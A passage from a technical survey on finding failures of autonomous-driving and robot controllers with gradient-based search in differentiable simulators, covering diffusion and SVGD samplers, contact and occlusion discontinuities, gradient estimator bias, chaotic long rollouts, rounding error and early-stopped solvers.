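The function k is large for nearby particles and small for distant ones, and its gradient is taken with respect to xⱼ. The first term pulls neighbouring particles towards high probability, and the second pushes them apart. After a robot fails at a real manipulation task, *Fail2Progress* (2025) uses this kind of method to generate varied simulated scenes, which are used to train a model that predicts the effects of the robot's skills.

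Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *From Particles to Perils*, apply SVGD to driving tests in CARLA. They train a small network on earlier near misses to predict danger, and follow its gradient instead of the simulator's. Each of their five particles is the starting position and heading of one road user, so SVGD's repulsion spreads the traffic out within a test. Most of the variety between tests comes from another component, which picks the random candidate that differs most from all previous tests. Without it, their measure of variety on one map fell from 0.331 to 0.301, about the same as with a genetic algorithm.

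Against Apollo, an open-source driving system, their method caused violations in 18% to 30% of runs, depending on the map. Their version of KING, which starts from random positions and also follows the danger network, caused them in 15% to 26%. On two of the four maps, the difference could be due to chance. Violations also include crossing a solid line and standing still for too long, so these percentages are not collision rates. Increasing the pull towards danger fivefold made the particles collapse into a single group, with road users stacked unrealistically on top of each other.

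In *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)*, Khandait, Biswas and colleagues (2026) sample from a distribution much like RADIUM's, p(z)e^(βS(z)). Here z contains a system's inputs and its predicted response, p is a diffusion model trained on random simulations, and S is a network that predicts how close z is to failure. The gradient of S steers each step of the diffusion model, so the simulator can remain a black box. They prove that, of all distributions with the same average S, this one is closest to p. It produces failures more often than p does exactly when e^(βS) is higher on average among failures than among safe runs.

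That condition helps to explain where DiffTilt did badly. In the automatic-transmission benchmark, many different inputs give the same score on the rules about gear changes, so S has little slope for the search to follow. DiffTilt failed in every trial on two of those four rules, while FReaK, the search based on a linear learned model, succeeded in all of them. On a rule about the spacing of five cars, DiffTilt found a violation in all ten trials, using an average of 10 to 18 simulations, compared with 110.5 for FReaK. But those figures leave out the 4,000 random examples used to train the diffusion model. When the model was trained on 500 examples, DiffTilt succeeded in only five or six of ten trials. The trained model can be reused for many rules on the same system, so DiffTilt makes most sense for a tester with many rules to check. Khandait and colleagues stop each trial at the first failure,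 so their results give little evidence about the variety of failures DiffTilt can find.

Some samplers find varied failures without gradients from the simulator. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) trains a diffusion model to generate sensor errors that lead to a collision, given the starting state and a target margin. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applies diffusion-based sampling and adaptive stress testing to a commercial planner. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) tests coverage most directly, by comparing generated failures with those from plain random simulation. Its diffusion model scored 0.89 on density, a measure of how well the two sets match, while the cross-entropy method scored 0.64. In one scenario, the cross-entropy method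 largely missed two groups of failures that were prominent in the random simulations.

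## Contact, occlusion and other jumps that mislead the gradient

Gradient ascent and the Langevin sampler both use the slope at φ to predict the cost a short step away. The prediction can fail where a small change in φ affects, for example, whether two cars touch, a tyre slips, a legged robot falls or a controller switches to emergency braking during the rollout.

Stress tests often run into these jumps, because the jumps tend to lie on the boundary between success and failure, which the search moves toward. Training usually pushes a driving controller away from collisions, so fewer of its rollouts contain one as it improves. Walking robots are different, since their feet hit the ground in every rollout. Most experiments on faulty contact gradients involve training controllers, planning motions or fitting physical parameters, so they may understate how much these gradients hinder an adversarial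 search.

### Kinks, jumps and flat regions

Suppose a delivery robot parks on a 10° ramp, and the cost is the distance it slides in two seconds. If the friction coefficient is above 0.176, the tangent of the slope angle, the robot doesn't move. Below that value, each further drop of 0.01 adds about 19 cm to the slide. The cost has a kink at 0.176, where its derivative changes from zero to −19.3 m per unit of friction. The derivative is undefined at the kink, so the simulator returns whichever value its code happens to compute.

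A kink does little harm by itself, because the cost doesn't jump there. Averaging first-order gradients over random perturbations still gives the right slope for the smoothed cost. At a friction of 0.2, a single unperturbed rollout would give a slope of zero. With perturbations that have a standard deviation of 0.02, the robot slides in about 12% of rollouts. Each of those has a slope of −19.3 and the rest have a slope of zero, so the average is about −2.3 and the adversary correctly lowers the friction.

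Jumps are worse, and occur when a parameter changes which objects touch, or in what order. Shu and colleagues describe an example from early animation research, in which a particle bounces off an obstacle with flat faces. The particle's final position varies smoothly as long as it hits the same face, but jumps when the point of impact crosses a corner. The derivative is correct for one face but contains no information about the next. Similarly, a skidding car that clips a parked van before the kerb may end up far from one that hits the kerb first, even though their paths were only a few millimetres apart.

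A cost that depends on contact is flat where no contact occurs. Shu and colleagues launched a chain of masses and springs at a wall and differentiated the total contact energy with respect to the launch velocity. Five of the 60 velocities they tried were too low for the chain to reach the wall within 120 time steps, and the derivative at all five was exactly zero. They point out that this does no harm when minimising the contact energy, because zero is already the best value. An adversary wants to maximise it, so those five velocities are the worst places to start. The proportion depends on the range of velocities tested, and it could be much higher in a scene where only a few settings lead to contact.

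The usual remedy is a margin, such as the distance between the chain and the wall, which has a useful slope long before they touch. But a margin doesn't help if the adversary can influence the outcome only through a collision. *Differentiable Simulation of Hard Contacts with Soft Gradients for Learning and Control* (Paulus, Geist and colleagues, 2025) gives a billiards example, where the cost is the distance between the black ball and a target, and the parameter is the force on the white ball. If the white ball misses the black one, the gradient is zero, even though the cost is a distance. A stress test would have the same problem if the adversary had to knock a box off a shelf and into a robot's path.

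Some zero gradients also reflect the physics accurately. Shu and colleagues give the example of a ball that drops onto a table and comes to rest. Its final position doesn't depend on the height of the drop, so the adversary should change something else.

### Occlusion and saturated controls

Rendered camera images also contain jumps, because each ray takes its colour from the nearest surface. Suppose a pedestrian in a dark coat (brightness 0.2) steps in front of a bright wall (0.8), and one pixel covers 2 cm of the wall. As the pedestrian moves across that pixel, its brightness should fall by 0.3 per centimetre. A simple renderer that traces one ray through the centre of the pixel returns 0.8 until the edge of the coat reaches the ray, then 0.2. The derivative of the rendered brightness with respect to the pedestrian's position is zero on both sides of this jump.

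Tracing 100 rays per pixel improves the picture but not this derivative, because every ray still contributes zero. Differentiable renderers can correct the error by adding a term for the moving edge. Here that term is the brightness difference of −0.6 divided by the pixel's width of 2 cm. Without it, the gradient may still be right for lighting and surface colour, which change the brightness along each ray smoothly. The error is therefore easy to overlook when the adversary controls both the lighting and the pedestrian. Dawson and colleagues suspected that occlusion was why plain gradient attacks did poorly on their camera tasks.

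Controllers can block the gradient too. If a network outputs a command for 130% of full braking, the car's software clips it to 100%. Dimming the scene might lower the network's output to 110%, but the car would brake just as hard. The derivative of the clipped command with respect to the network's output is zero, so the indirect path through the controller contributes nothing to the gradient. A smooth limit helps only slightly. The tanh function, which many networks use to bound their outputs, has a slope of about 0.01 when its input is 3, so only about 1% of the gradient gets through. Saturation is most likely in the emergencies that adversarial search is designed to create, when a controller brakes or steers as hard as it can.

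A mode switch combines a flat region with a jump. Suppose emergency braking starts when an obstacle detector's confidence exceeds 0.5. Reducing the confidence from 0.9 to 0.6 doesn't change the car's behaviour, but reducing it to 0.49 prevents the car from braking. If the tester can read the network's internal values, they can include the confidence, or the braking command before clipping, in the adversary's objective. This gives the search a gradient to follow even while the car's behaviour stays the same.

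### Why averaging cannot rescue a pass/fail cost

The braking car shows exactly what goes wrong at a jump. Let the cost be 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. Friction is m + 0.1ε, where m is its mean and ε is a standard normal random number, and the car collides when friction is below 0.417. The average cost is then the probability of a collision:

P(m) = ∫ n(ε) dε, for ε from −∞ to (0.417 − m)/0.1

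Here n is the standard normal density. The mean m appears only in the upper limit of the integral, so differentiating gives the density at that limit times the rate at which the limit moves:

dP/dm = −n((0.417 − m)/0.1)/0.1

At m = 0.7, this is −0.073. Lowering the mean friction by 0.01 therefore raises the probability of a collision by roughly a third.

The first-order estimator instead averages the derivatives of the individual rollouts. With a pass/fail cost, these are all zero except at a friction of exactly 0.417, which has probability zero. The average is therefore zero however many rollouts the tester runs. The estimator differentiates the integrand but omits the effect of the integral's limit moving.

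The error is harder to notice when the cost also has a smooth part. *Fast and Correct Gradient-Based Optimisation for Probabilistic Programming via Smoothing* (Khajwal, Ong and Wagner, 2023) gives an example from statistical inference. The search maximises the expected value of an objective equal to −θ²/2, plus 1 whenever θ plus a standard normal random number is at least zero. The true slope of this expected value is −θ + n(θ), where n is the standard normal density, but the first-order estimate is −θ. A search that follows the estimate stops at θ = 0, while the maximum is at about 0.37. The same could happen to an adversary whose cost combines a passenger-comfort score with a fixed bonus for a crash. The gradient would look reasonable, but the adversary would increase discomfort and ignore the bonus.

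The score-function estimator is still right on average. For the braking car, it averages the cost times ε/0.1. Safe rollouts contribute zero, and each collision contributes about −31. On average, one rollout in 430 ends in a collision, so the expected estimate is −0.073, which matches the true slope. But a batch of 430 rollouts has a 37% chance of containing no collision, and then this estimate is zero too. Estimating the slope to within 10% (one standard error) takes about 43,000 rollouts, as many as estimating the collision probability to the same precision by counting collisions. Subtracting the cost of the unperturbed rollout doesn't help, because that rollout is safe and its cost is zero.

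### Steep costs that look precise

Many simulators replace each jump with a steep ramp, which makes the first-order estimator unbiased in theory. Suh and colleagues show that it can still be badly wrong in practice, and that the error may not be visible in the samples.

Suppose the braking car's cost rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 over a narrow range of friction centred on 0.417. A rollout on the ramp has a steep slope, and every other rollout has a slope of zero. The average is still about −0.073, but it now depends on rare rollouts:

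| Width of the ramp | Rollouts that land on it | Slope there | Chance that 100 rollouts all give zero | Rollouts needed for 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 in 1,370 | −100 | 93% | 137,000 |
| 0.001 | 1 in 13,700 | −1,000 | 99.3% | 1.4 million |
| 0.0001 | 1 in 137,000 | −10,000 | 99.93% | 14 million |

With a ramp 0.001 wide, a batch of 100 rollouts almost always gives a gradient estimate of zero with no spread between samples, so the estimate looks perfectly precise. If one rollout lands on the ramp, the estimate is −10, about 140 times the true value. The score-function estimator needs about 43,000 rollouts at any of these widths.

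Suh and colleagues call this "empirical bias" and define it with three numbers. With probability at least 1 − β, the estimate falls in a set of ordinary outcomes. Within that set, the estimate differs from the set's average by at most S, but that average is at least Δ from the true mean. For one rollout with the 0.001 ramp, β is 0.00007, Δ is about 0.073 and S is zero. They prove that a small β with a sizeable Δ implies a large true variance. A tester who calculates the variance from a small batch can still get zero, because the batch probably contains none of the rare outcomes that make the true variance large.

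Friction produces such ramps in real simulators. The friction force on a sliding object reverses abruptly when the object changes direction, and simulators commonly smooth the reversal over a small range of speeds, called the slip tolerance. A smaller tolerance makes the motion more realistic but the ramp steeper. In one of Suh and colleagues' motion-planning tests, the first-order search initially improved faster, then got much worse because its gradient did not reflect that an object was about to slide off the box beneath it.

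In another of their tests, a ball has to transfer as much angular momentum as possible to a pivoting bar. Striking further along the bar transfers more, so the first-order search keeps moving the ball outwards until the ball misses the bar and the search cannot recover. An adversarial search that is turning a glancing collision into a more serious one could overshoot in the same way and lose the failure it had already found, so it should save every failure as it goes.

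It is unclear how often empirical bias matters in practice. *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* reproduced the effect with a steep sigmoid function, but found that the bias played a minimal role in training controllers on standard robotics tasks, where controlling ordinary variance was enough. This is good evidence about training on those tasks, but weaker evidence about stress tests, whose searches spend much of their time near the boundary where the steep ramps are.

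### Do contact simulators return the right slope?

Even when a cost has no real jump, a simulator can create one by dividing time into steps. For example, a ball might fall at a constant 2 m/s, without gravity, and bounce off the floor at the same speed. Starting it 1 mm higher delays the bounce, so the ball is 1 mm lower at the end of the run. The slope of its final height with respect to its starting height is therefore −1.

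A simple simulator checks for a collision once per time step and reverses the velocity when it finds one. As long as the bounce happens in the same step, raising the start by 1 mm raises the whole path by 1 mm, so the derivative of final height with respect to starting height is +1. When the start is high enough to delay the bounce by one step, the final height drops. With 480 steps per second, the final height repeatedly rises by 4.2 mm and then drops by 8.3 mm as the starting height increases. The overall trend has a slope of −1, but the derivative is +1 almost everywhere. Smaller time steps shrink these rises and drops without changing the derivative.

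*DiffTaichi* (2019), which introduced the simulator of that name, identified this problem and corrected it by calculating the moment of impact within the step. The correction barely changes the simulated motion but gives the right gradient. This case is an exception to the earlier advice to prefer the derivative of the computation that ran, because without the correction that derivative is exact but points the wrong way for any change larger than a few millimetres.

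*Differentiable Physics Simulations with Contacts* (Zhong, Han and Brikis, 2022) tests how common such errors are across contact simulators. It covers several ways of modelling contact, including stiff springs, corrections that move overlapping objects apart, and velocity changes that the simulator calculates directly or by solving an optimisation problem. The table shows results for the bounce above and for a second task, in which gradient descent adjusts the velocity of a thrown ball until it hits a target.

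| Contact model | Slope of final height (correct: −1) | Path found to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Complementarity (Nimble), with impact time | −1.00 | Off the floor and a wall |
| Convex optimisation, with impact time | −1.00 | Off the floor and a wall |
| Convex optimisation, without impact time | +1.00 | Off the floor only |
| Direct velocity change, with impact time | −1.00 | Off the floor and a wall |
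| Direct velocity change, without impact time | +1.00 | Off the floor only |
| Springs (Warp) | −1.57 | Off the floor and a wall |
| Springs (Brax) | +1.00 | Off the floor only |
| Position correction (Warp) | 0.00 | Off the floor and a wall |
| Position correction (Brax) | 0.00 | Off the floor and a wall |

Only the methods that calculate the impact time got the first slope right. Position correction gives a slope of almost zero because it always places the ball on the floor after a collision, which erases the effect of the starting height. The two spring models give slopes with opposite signs, which Zhong and colleagues think may come from details such as the stiffness.

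All nine versions hit the target in the second task, so a wrong gradient doesn't always prevent a search from succeeding, but it can change which solution the search finds. The versions whose first gradient had one sign threw the ball harder towards the wall, and the others threw it in the opposite direction. Two testers who attacked the same controller with different engines could likewise find different failures.

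In a third task, one ball had to push another towards a target, and none of the simulators returned the correct gradients. Four of the nine versions (both spring models and the two without impact times) failed to get close to the best solution. Zhong, Han and Dey (2023), in *Improving Gradient Computation for Differentiable Physics Simulation with Contacts*, trace the remaining errors to the direction of the contact force. A floor always pushes straight up, but the direction in which two balls push each other depends on where they are when they meet. Correcting both the timing and the direction allowed their search to match the known solution. Stress tests usually involve moving objects, so this correction matters more for adversarial search than the one for a fixed floor.

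Later work confirms that the problem also occurs beyond idealised bounces. *Rethinking Optimization with Differentiable Simulation from a Global Perspective* (2022) found significant difficulties in Warp with friction and imperfect elasticity included. Researchers are still extending the corrections to new shapes, as in *Exact Collision Gradients for Ellipsoids in Differentiable Simulation* (2026).

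Correct impact timing doesn't remove genuine jumps, however. Suh and colleagues used correct timing when they trained a simple controller to hit balls to a target with a paddle. The controller trained with first-order gradients still missed many balls, because the outcome jumps between a ball hitting the paddle and flying past it. Training with zeroth-order gradients succeeded, as did training with a mixture of the two.

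### Softer contact and its price

Softening replaces a hard rule with a gradual one. In the simplest version, a spring pushes two objects apart with a force proportional to how far they overlap. Velocity then changes continuously, and the gradient exists throughout the collision.

Choosing the stiffness is difficult. In Suh and colleagues' test of one block pushing another, first-order gradients did better than zeroth-order ones with a spring constant of 10 and worse with 1,000. In Zhong and colleagues' two-ball task, a stiffness of 100 made the contact too soft to represent the collision, and the starting cost was 2.39 instead of about 2.06. A stiffness of 100,000 made the search unstable.

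Inaccurate contact modelling may only make a trained controller somewhat worse, but it can lead a tester to report a failure caused by the softened physics. For the robot on the 10° ramp, a friction coefficient of 0.3 is more than enough to hold it in place. But a simulator with a slip tolerance of 1 cm/s gives a stationary object no friction, so the robot begins to slide. It settles at 5.9 mm/s, the speed at which the softened friction balances gravity, and moves 35 cm in a minute. If the test requires the robot to stay within 30 cm of where it parked, the search will report a failure that could not happen with hard friction.

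Softening can hide failures as well. If a 1 kg part hits a surface at 1 m/s, and the surface has a stiffness of 10,000 N/m and no damping, the peak force is 100 N. If the tester lowers the stiffness to 100 N/m, the peak force falls to 10 N and the part sinks 10 cm into the surface. A search for impacts above 50 N would find this collision at the original stiffness but miss it at the lower one.

The tester can avoid false reports by using softened physics only to choose the next φ, then running that φ with hard contact to check whether the controller fails. This doesn't recover the hidden failures, since the search may never visit them. Suh and colleagues suggest that controller training could start with smooth physics and gradually make it more realistic. An adversary could follow the same schedule, though the gradients would become less reliable as the physics hardened.

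Barrier methods soften contact without letting objects overlap, by adding a repulsive energy that rises without limit as the gap between two objects closes. Incremental Potential Contact, a barrier method for deformable objects, also shortens any solver step that would make objects intersect. Its gradient is accurate if the solver converges and the pair of closest features on the two objects, such as a corner and a face, isn't about to change. Shu and colleagues warn that some solvers alter their matrix of second derivatives to keep the simulation stable, and that reusing the altered matrix to compute the gradient gives only an approximation.

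A barrier also provides some gradient just before contact, but only within its range. If the repulsion begins at a gap of 1 mm, an object a metre away still has no contact gradient. Widening the range would give the adversary a gradient from more distant objects, but the simulated objects would then push each other apart without touching.

### Softening only the gradient

Recent simulators avoid this trade-off by simulating with one contact model and computing gradients from another. Paulus and colleagues' DiffMJX builds on the MuJoCo physics engine and offers this option, along with a more accurate derivative of the original model.

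MuJoCo's contact behaves like a very stiff spring. At its default time step of 0.002 s, Paulus and colleagues found that the distance travelled by a bouncing object oscillated rapidly as its initial velocity changed, which made the gradient fluctuate wildly. Unlike the sawtooth from instantaneous bounces, these errors shrink with the time step, because the spring force is continuous. DiffMJX therefore takes small steps during collisions and larger ones at other times. In a test with a bouncing cube, this reduced the gradient error by several orders of magnitude for the same computing time. Paulus and colleagues also had to smooth the collision detector, which used separate rules for cases such as a cylinder lying flat or at an angle.

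Even accurate derivatives are zero when nothing touches, so an optional part of DiffMJX, "contacts from distance", adds small artificial forces between nearby objects. In the simulation itself, these forces would make a four-legged robot hover above the ground. DiffMJX therefore applies them only in the backward pass, using the same straight-through trick that Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues used for cart-pole. The motion and the cost match the original simulator, while the gradient reflects how objects would affect each other if contact began slightly earlier. In the billiards example, this gives a useful gradient even when the white ball misses.

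The test closest to an adversary's problem is a simulated game of tennis, in which a prosthetic arm must bounce a ball back to a muscle-driven hand. The objective is only the distance between the ball and its target, and the ball initially misses both hands. Gradient-based planning failed without the artificial forces and succeeded with them. A planner that tried up to 1,024 random plans at a time came close. The artificial forces were unnecessary when the task was to swap two balls already resting in the hand, because gravity kept the balls in contact with the hand.

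Two details from these experiments should carry over to stress tests. Paulus and colleagues limited the size of each gradient because contact changed its scale enormously. They also kept the best plan from all iterations instead of the last one, because the cost didn't improve steadily. An adversary would likewise keep the φ with the highest cost from all iterations.

Failures found this way are still failures of the unsoftened simulator, which is the main advantage for a tester. But the search direction may not be the gradient of J or of any other cost, so, as Shu and colleagues note, the usual convergence guarantees don't apply. The artificial forces also act only within a range the tester chooses, so an object that starts beyond it still has a gradient of zero. The published tests involve planning movements and estimating a cube's size, so it is not yet known how many more failures the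 method would find in a fixed controller.

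## Long runs, rounding and unfinished solvers

A gradient can mislead a search even when the cost has no jumps. If φ doesn't set the starting state, the sensitivity of the final state to φ is

S_T = Σₜ [A(T−1) A(T−2) ⋯ A(t+1)] B(t)

In the recursion Sₜ₊₁ = AₜSₜ + Bₜ, a parameter that acts at step t influences the end of the run through a product with one factor for every later step. If each factor were the number 1.1, the product of 100 of them would be about 13,800, and if each were 0.9, it would be about 0.00003.

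A tiny product may be correct, because the controller may have corrected an early disturbance. In that case, the adversary should try something else. In some simulations, the derivative neither shrinks toward zero nor grows exponentially. The position of the braking car has a derivative of −9.81r²/2 after r seconds of braking, so doubling the time only quadruples it. Exponential growth requires a deviation that grows faster as it gets larger, like the lean of a falling pole.

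With several state variables, each factor is a matrix that can stretch some directions and shrink others. *Gradients are Not All You Need* (Metz, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) relates the growth to the eigenvalues of these matrices. Products tend to explode if the largest eigenvalue is usually above 1 and to vanish if it is usually below 1. This rule is reliable when the matrix stays the same but can fail when it changes from step to step. Suppose one step sets the first variable to twice the second and the second to zero, and the next step does the reverse. Both matrices have only zero eigenvalues, yet together they quadruple the second variable. The growth therefore has to be measured over the whole run.

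### How the controller changes the product

*Learning Visuomotor Quadrotor Flight Through Dynamic Narrow Gaps via Differentiable Simulation* (Bianco, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compares gradient estimators on a system simple enough to show the controller's role. The state is a single number, the deviation from zero. At each step, the physics multiplies the deviation by a number a and the controller subtracts half of the old deviation, so together they multiply it by a − 0.5. If a is 1.4, the deviation would grow without the controller, but with it the factor is 0.9 and the deviation shrinks. If a rises to 1.6, the factor with the same controller is 1.1 and the deviation grows.

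A stress test tends to push the system in that direction, because ice and gusts make a controller's corrections less effective. If a motor or brake saturates, the factor becomes *a*. With a factor of 1.4 per step, a deviation grows about 840-fold in 20 steps. A search can therefore start with well-behaved gradients and lose them as it approaches a failure.

KING's shortcut of leaving out the indirect path also requires that sensitivities stay manageable without the controller's damping. They do in KING because its gradient passes only through the adversaries' bicycle model, where sensitivities grow polynomially. For a drone or a walking robot, leaving out the controller's reactions would give the sensitivities of an uncontrolled machine, which are multiplied by 1.4 at each step instead of 0.9.

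Learned controllers don't always damp deviations, even when they perform well. *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) measures the Lyapunov exponent, the average logarithmic growth rate of a tiny deviation, for controllers trained with three leading algorithms. A growth factor of 1.1 per step corresponds to an exponent of about 0.095. The study found positive exponents for all three algorithms when a simulated two-legged robot stood, walked or ran, and when a simulated cheetah ran. These results are directly relevant to stress tests because the controllers were already trained and only the state changed.

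### Correct derivatives that predict almost nothing

In a chaotic system, nearby trajectories separate exponentially but stay within a bounded region. For example, a tiny push may change where a walking robot's feet land while its gait continues. The derivative of a single rollout can then be correct but enormous. Suppose it is 13,800 m per unit of φ, but the robot's final position can vary by only 10 m. Extrapolating from the derivative must then give the wrong position for any change in φ larger than about 0.0007, because the predicted shift would exceed 10 m.

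The cost surface in such a region is finely corrugated, and averaging can flatten the corrugations. Metz and colleagues illustrate this with a formula that amounts to

J(x) = 0.1 sin(kx) + (x/10)² + 0.1

Averaging the cost over Gaussian perturbations of x with a standard deviation of 0.3 gives a slope of 0.1 at x = 5 for any large k. The slope at a single point, however, swings between about −1.9 and 2.1 when k is 20, and between −9.9 and 10.1 when k is 100. Estimating the average slope to within 10% (one standard error) from first-order gradients takes about 20,000 samples at k = 20 and 500,000 at k = 100. A score-function estimate with the average cost as its baseline takes about 760 samples at either k, because it uses the height of the ripples in the cost, not their steepness.

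Parmas, Rasmussen and colleagues (*PIPPS*, 2018) found this problem while training a controller to swing up a pole on a cart. They simulated 1,000 trajectories with a learned model, kept the random numbers fixed, and moved the controller's weights in one random direction. The first-order gradient was accurate at the start of the sweep, but by the end its variance was about 400,000 times as large. They calculated that an accurate estimate there would take about 400 million trajectories.

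With the random numbers fixed, the gradient was the exact derivative of the average cost over those 1,000 trajectories. Score-function estimates agreed with finite differences taken over steps too large for the ripples to matter, so the true average was still smooth. The task involved no contact and the runs lasted only about 30 control steps, so the problem can appear without hard collisions or very long runs.

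First-order gradients did work on some tasks, though. On one version of the cart-pole task, they trained a successful controller in 74% of 100 attempts, compared with 96% for a score-function method. On a unicycle-balancing task, they succeeded in 80% of attempts, compared with 47% for the score-function method.

Metz and colleagues showed that the problem was much more general, with examples from robotics, molecular dynamics and the training of optimisers. They trace discussion of it to climate modelling around 2000. Their robotics example is Ant, a four-legged robot with a neural-network controller, simulated in Brax. The loss became more jagged as the run lengthened. Its average over random seeds looked smooth, but the variance of the gradient still grew exponentially with the number of steps. They used double precision throughout, so coarse rounding wasn't the cause.

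Discounting, which gives later costs less weight, doesn't always help. According to *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (2023), the total cost over an endless run can fail to be differentiable at any useful point if trajectories separate faster than the weights shrink. With a discount of 0.99 per step, separation that grows by a factor of 1.1 per step is more than enough. A stress test ends after a fixed number of steps, so the derivative of its total cost can still exist, but it may be too large to use.

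These studies vary the controller's weights, but their conclusions should also apply to scenario parameters, because the factors that make the gradient explode are the Aₜ, which are the same whatever parameter the search varies. The remedy applies less directly. Training optimises an average over noise, whereas a stress test that puts every random value into φ has no noise left to average over, so its objective has many closely spaced peaks and valleys. The tester can add small perturbations, follow the smoothed slope into a dangerous region, and then check individual rollouts there. If neighbouring scenarios have very different outcomes, even a modest number of random draws may include a failure.

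### Evidence from 2026

Newer experiments show that first-order gradients can work very well while the closed loop is stable. Bianco and colleagues measured the variance of the first-order and score-function estimators on their one-dimensional system, with noise in the motion and in the controller's actions. The first-order variance grew in proportion to the horizon T, and the score-function variance in proportion to T². At T = 20, the standard deviations were 2.38 and 27.93, so matching the variance of one first-order rollout would take an average over nearly 140 score-function rollouts.

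When a was raised from 0.5 to 1.55, both variances grew steeply as the closed-loop factor approached 1. The first-order estimator kept an advantage of more than a hundredfold until the factor reached 1, and lost it above 1.

The quadratic growth comes from multiplying the total cost by a sum of noise terms, one per step. The cost and the sum both have variance that grows with T. A stress test has the same structure if the adversary chooses a new gust or steering command at every step, but not if the only parameter is road friction, because the number of perturbations then doesn't grow with the length of the run.

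These variances come from the one-dimensional system, not the quadrotor in the study's title, but the quadrotor results are consistent with them. Bianco and colleagues trained the quadrotor to fly through a swinging gap by differentiating through entire 150-step flights. PPO, a common reinforcement-learning method that doesn't differentiate the simulator, succeeded in four of five runs, and those four needed 19 times as many simulated steps. PPO used different objective weights and a training curriculum, so the gradient estimator may not account for the whole difference. The flights were also smooth, and Bianco and colleagues list hard contact and long-horizon instability as untested.

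Humanoid robots are a harder case. In *∇Mimic*, Lu and Chen (2026) trained controllers for the Unitree G1 and recorded how gradients changed as they passed backwards through 32 control steps. The median stayed flat and the 99.9th percentile rose several-fold, but the largest gradient grew by eight or nine orders of magnitude. In one update, one of the 131,072 gradient samples was 2.2 billion times the median and triggered a safeguard that stopped training.

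Some of the extreme values came from contact geometry. When the robot's feet almost touched, the derivative of the contact direction grew as one over the distance between them. But gradients from a smooth, learned model of the robot grew over the 32 steps in much the same way, so Lu and Chen attribute this growth to long chains of derivatives and not to contact alone.

These results are more encouraging than those of the cart-pole sweep, because nearly all the gradients remained useful. The rare exceptions can still disrupt an adversarial search that uses Adam, because each one inflates Adam's running average of squared gradients and shrinks the steps that follow. After one gradient a billion times larger than usual, Adam's standard settings would make later steps tens of millions of times too small, and the search would need more than 30,000 iterations to recover, far more than most driving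 searches run.

Shu and colleagues also used their chain of masses and springs to test how repeated impacts affect the spread of gradients. They differentiated the contact energy for a group of launches whose velocities differed by about one part in a million. With one wall, the chain bounced once and flew away, and the spread of the gradients stayed at its 40-step level. With a second wall behind it, the chain kept bouncing, and the spread grew about seventy-fold between 40 and 1,300 steps.

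That growth is a doubling every 200 steps, or about 0.35% per step, far slower than in the humanoid experiment. Shu and colleagues say the growth doesn't establish chaos, because they didn't measure a Lyapunov exponent. The contrast between one wall and two still suggests that stress tests with repeated collisions are more at risk. A driving test usually ends at the first collision, whereas a walking robot hits the ground with every footstep.

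### When rounding changes the direction

Most simulators that run on graphics processors use single precision, which keeps about seven significant digits, while double precision keeps about sixteen. To find out whether the difference matters, Shu and colleagues computed the same gradient in both precisions for a chain of 24 masses and 23 springs. The parameters were the spring stiffnesses, and the cost was the squared distance from a target shape. They compared the gradients' directions by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when the gradients are parallel and 0 when they are perpendicular.

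The directions agreed to about three digits after 40 steps. The cosine between them fell to 0.79 at 80 steps, 0.64 at 160 and 0.48 at 320, which is an angle of about 61°. On different hardware, it was 0.65 at 160 steps and 0.25 at 320. The cost differed by at most 0.022%.

A small error can change a curve's slope much more than its height. Ripples with an amplitude of 0.1 mm, repeating every millimetre, hardly affect the height of a ramp, but they change its slope by up to 0.6. In the chain, rounding changed the positions and speeds by about one part in ten million after the first step and one in ten thousand by step 80, and the derivative along this slightly different path pointed in a different direction.

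Two further tests support that explanation. When Shu and colleagues simulated the motion in double precision and computed only the derivatives in single, the cosine stayed above 0.999. When they simulated the motion in single precision and computed the derivatives in double, the disagreement returned almost unchanged. A tester who wants a more accurate gradient should therefore increase the precision of the simulation first.

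A check for exploding gradients would have found nothing unusual, because the sensitivity of the chain's final state varied by a factor of only 15 over 300 steps. The directions diverged at 80 steps in this chain, but that horizon will differ in other simulators. In a stress test, single precision may send the search in a poor direction, but it should barely change the costs of the rollouts the search tries, so most pass/fail verdicts should stay the same.

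### Solvers that stop early

A similar error in direction arises when a simulator stops its solver early but differentiates the equation the solver was meant to solve. Shu and colleagues measured this error on one time step of the chain. They compared the derivative of the completed solver passes with the derivative that the implicit function theorem gives at the point where the solver stopped.

The two gradients agreed well after two passes for soft springs, but only after hundreds for the stiffest. After one to ten passes, the range typical of real-time simulation, the cosine between the gradients for the stiffest springs was only 0.1 to 0.3 (an angle of about 73° to 84°), and the difference between them was larger than the gradient itself. Because the error is the same every time, averaging repeated calculations doesn't reduce it.

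Shu and colleagues tested how much this affects optimisation by using both gradients to fit the spring stiffnesses of a shorter, softer chain over 12 time steps. On each of 40 random problems, the optimiser took 120 steps to reduce the distance from a target shape. They obtained the target in three ways: from the same unfinished solver, from a solver run to convergence, or by choosing a shape that no stiffnesses could produce. The table shows the median percentage of the initial loss that remained, first for the exact derivative of the run and then for the derivative of the equation.

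| Solver passes | Target from the same solver | Target from a finished solver | Unreachable target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 / 11 | 15 / 97 | 0.08 / 47 |
| 2 | 1.3 / 2.1 | 0.37 / 89 | 0.06 / 0.12 |
| 4 | 1.7 / 1.6 | 0.23 / 46 | 0.04 / 0.07 |
| 8 | 4.4 / 4.4 | 2.6 / 4.3 | 0.04 / 0.06 |
| 16 | 5.7 / 6.0 | 5.2 / 5.3 | 0.07 / 0.07 |

When the target came from the same solver, the inexact gradient did about as well as the exact one from two passes onwards, even though the median cosine between them at two passes was only 0.51. When the target came from a finished solver, the inexact gradient left 89% of the loss at two passes, while the exact one left less than 1%.

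The difference seems to depend on whether the optimiser has to compensate for the solver's error. If the same unfinished solver produced the target, the true stiffnesses reproduce the target exactly, because both results contain the same error. If a finished solver produced the target, the best stiffnesses must offset the unfinished solver's error, and the derivative of the equation doesn't account for how that error changes with stiffness.

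These fits used much softer springs than the ones that gave nearly perpendicular gradients, so they don't show how well an optimiser would work with such gradients. Every step also had a fixed relative length, so errors in the gradient's size had no effect.

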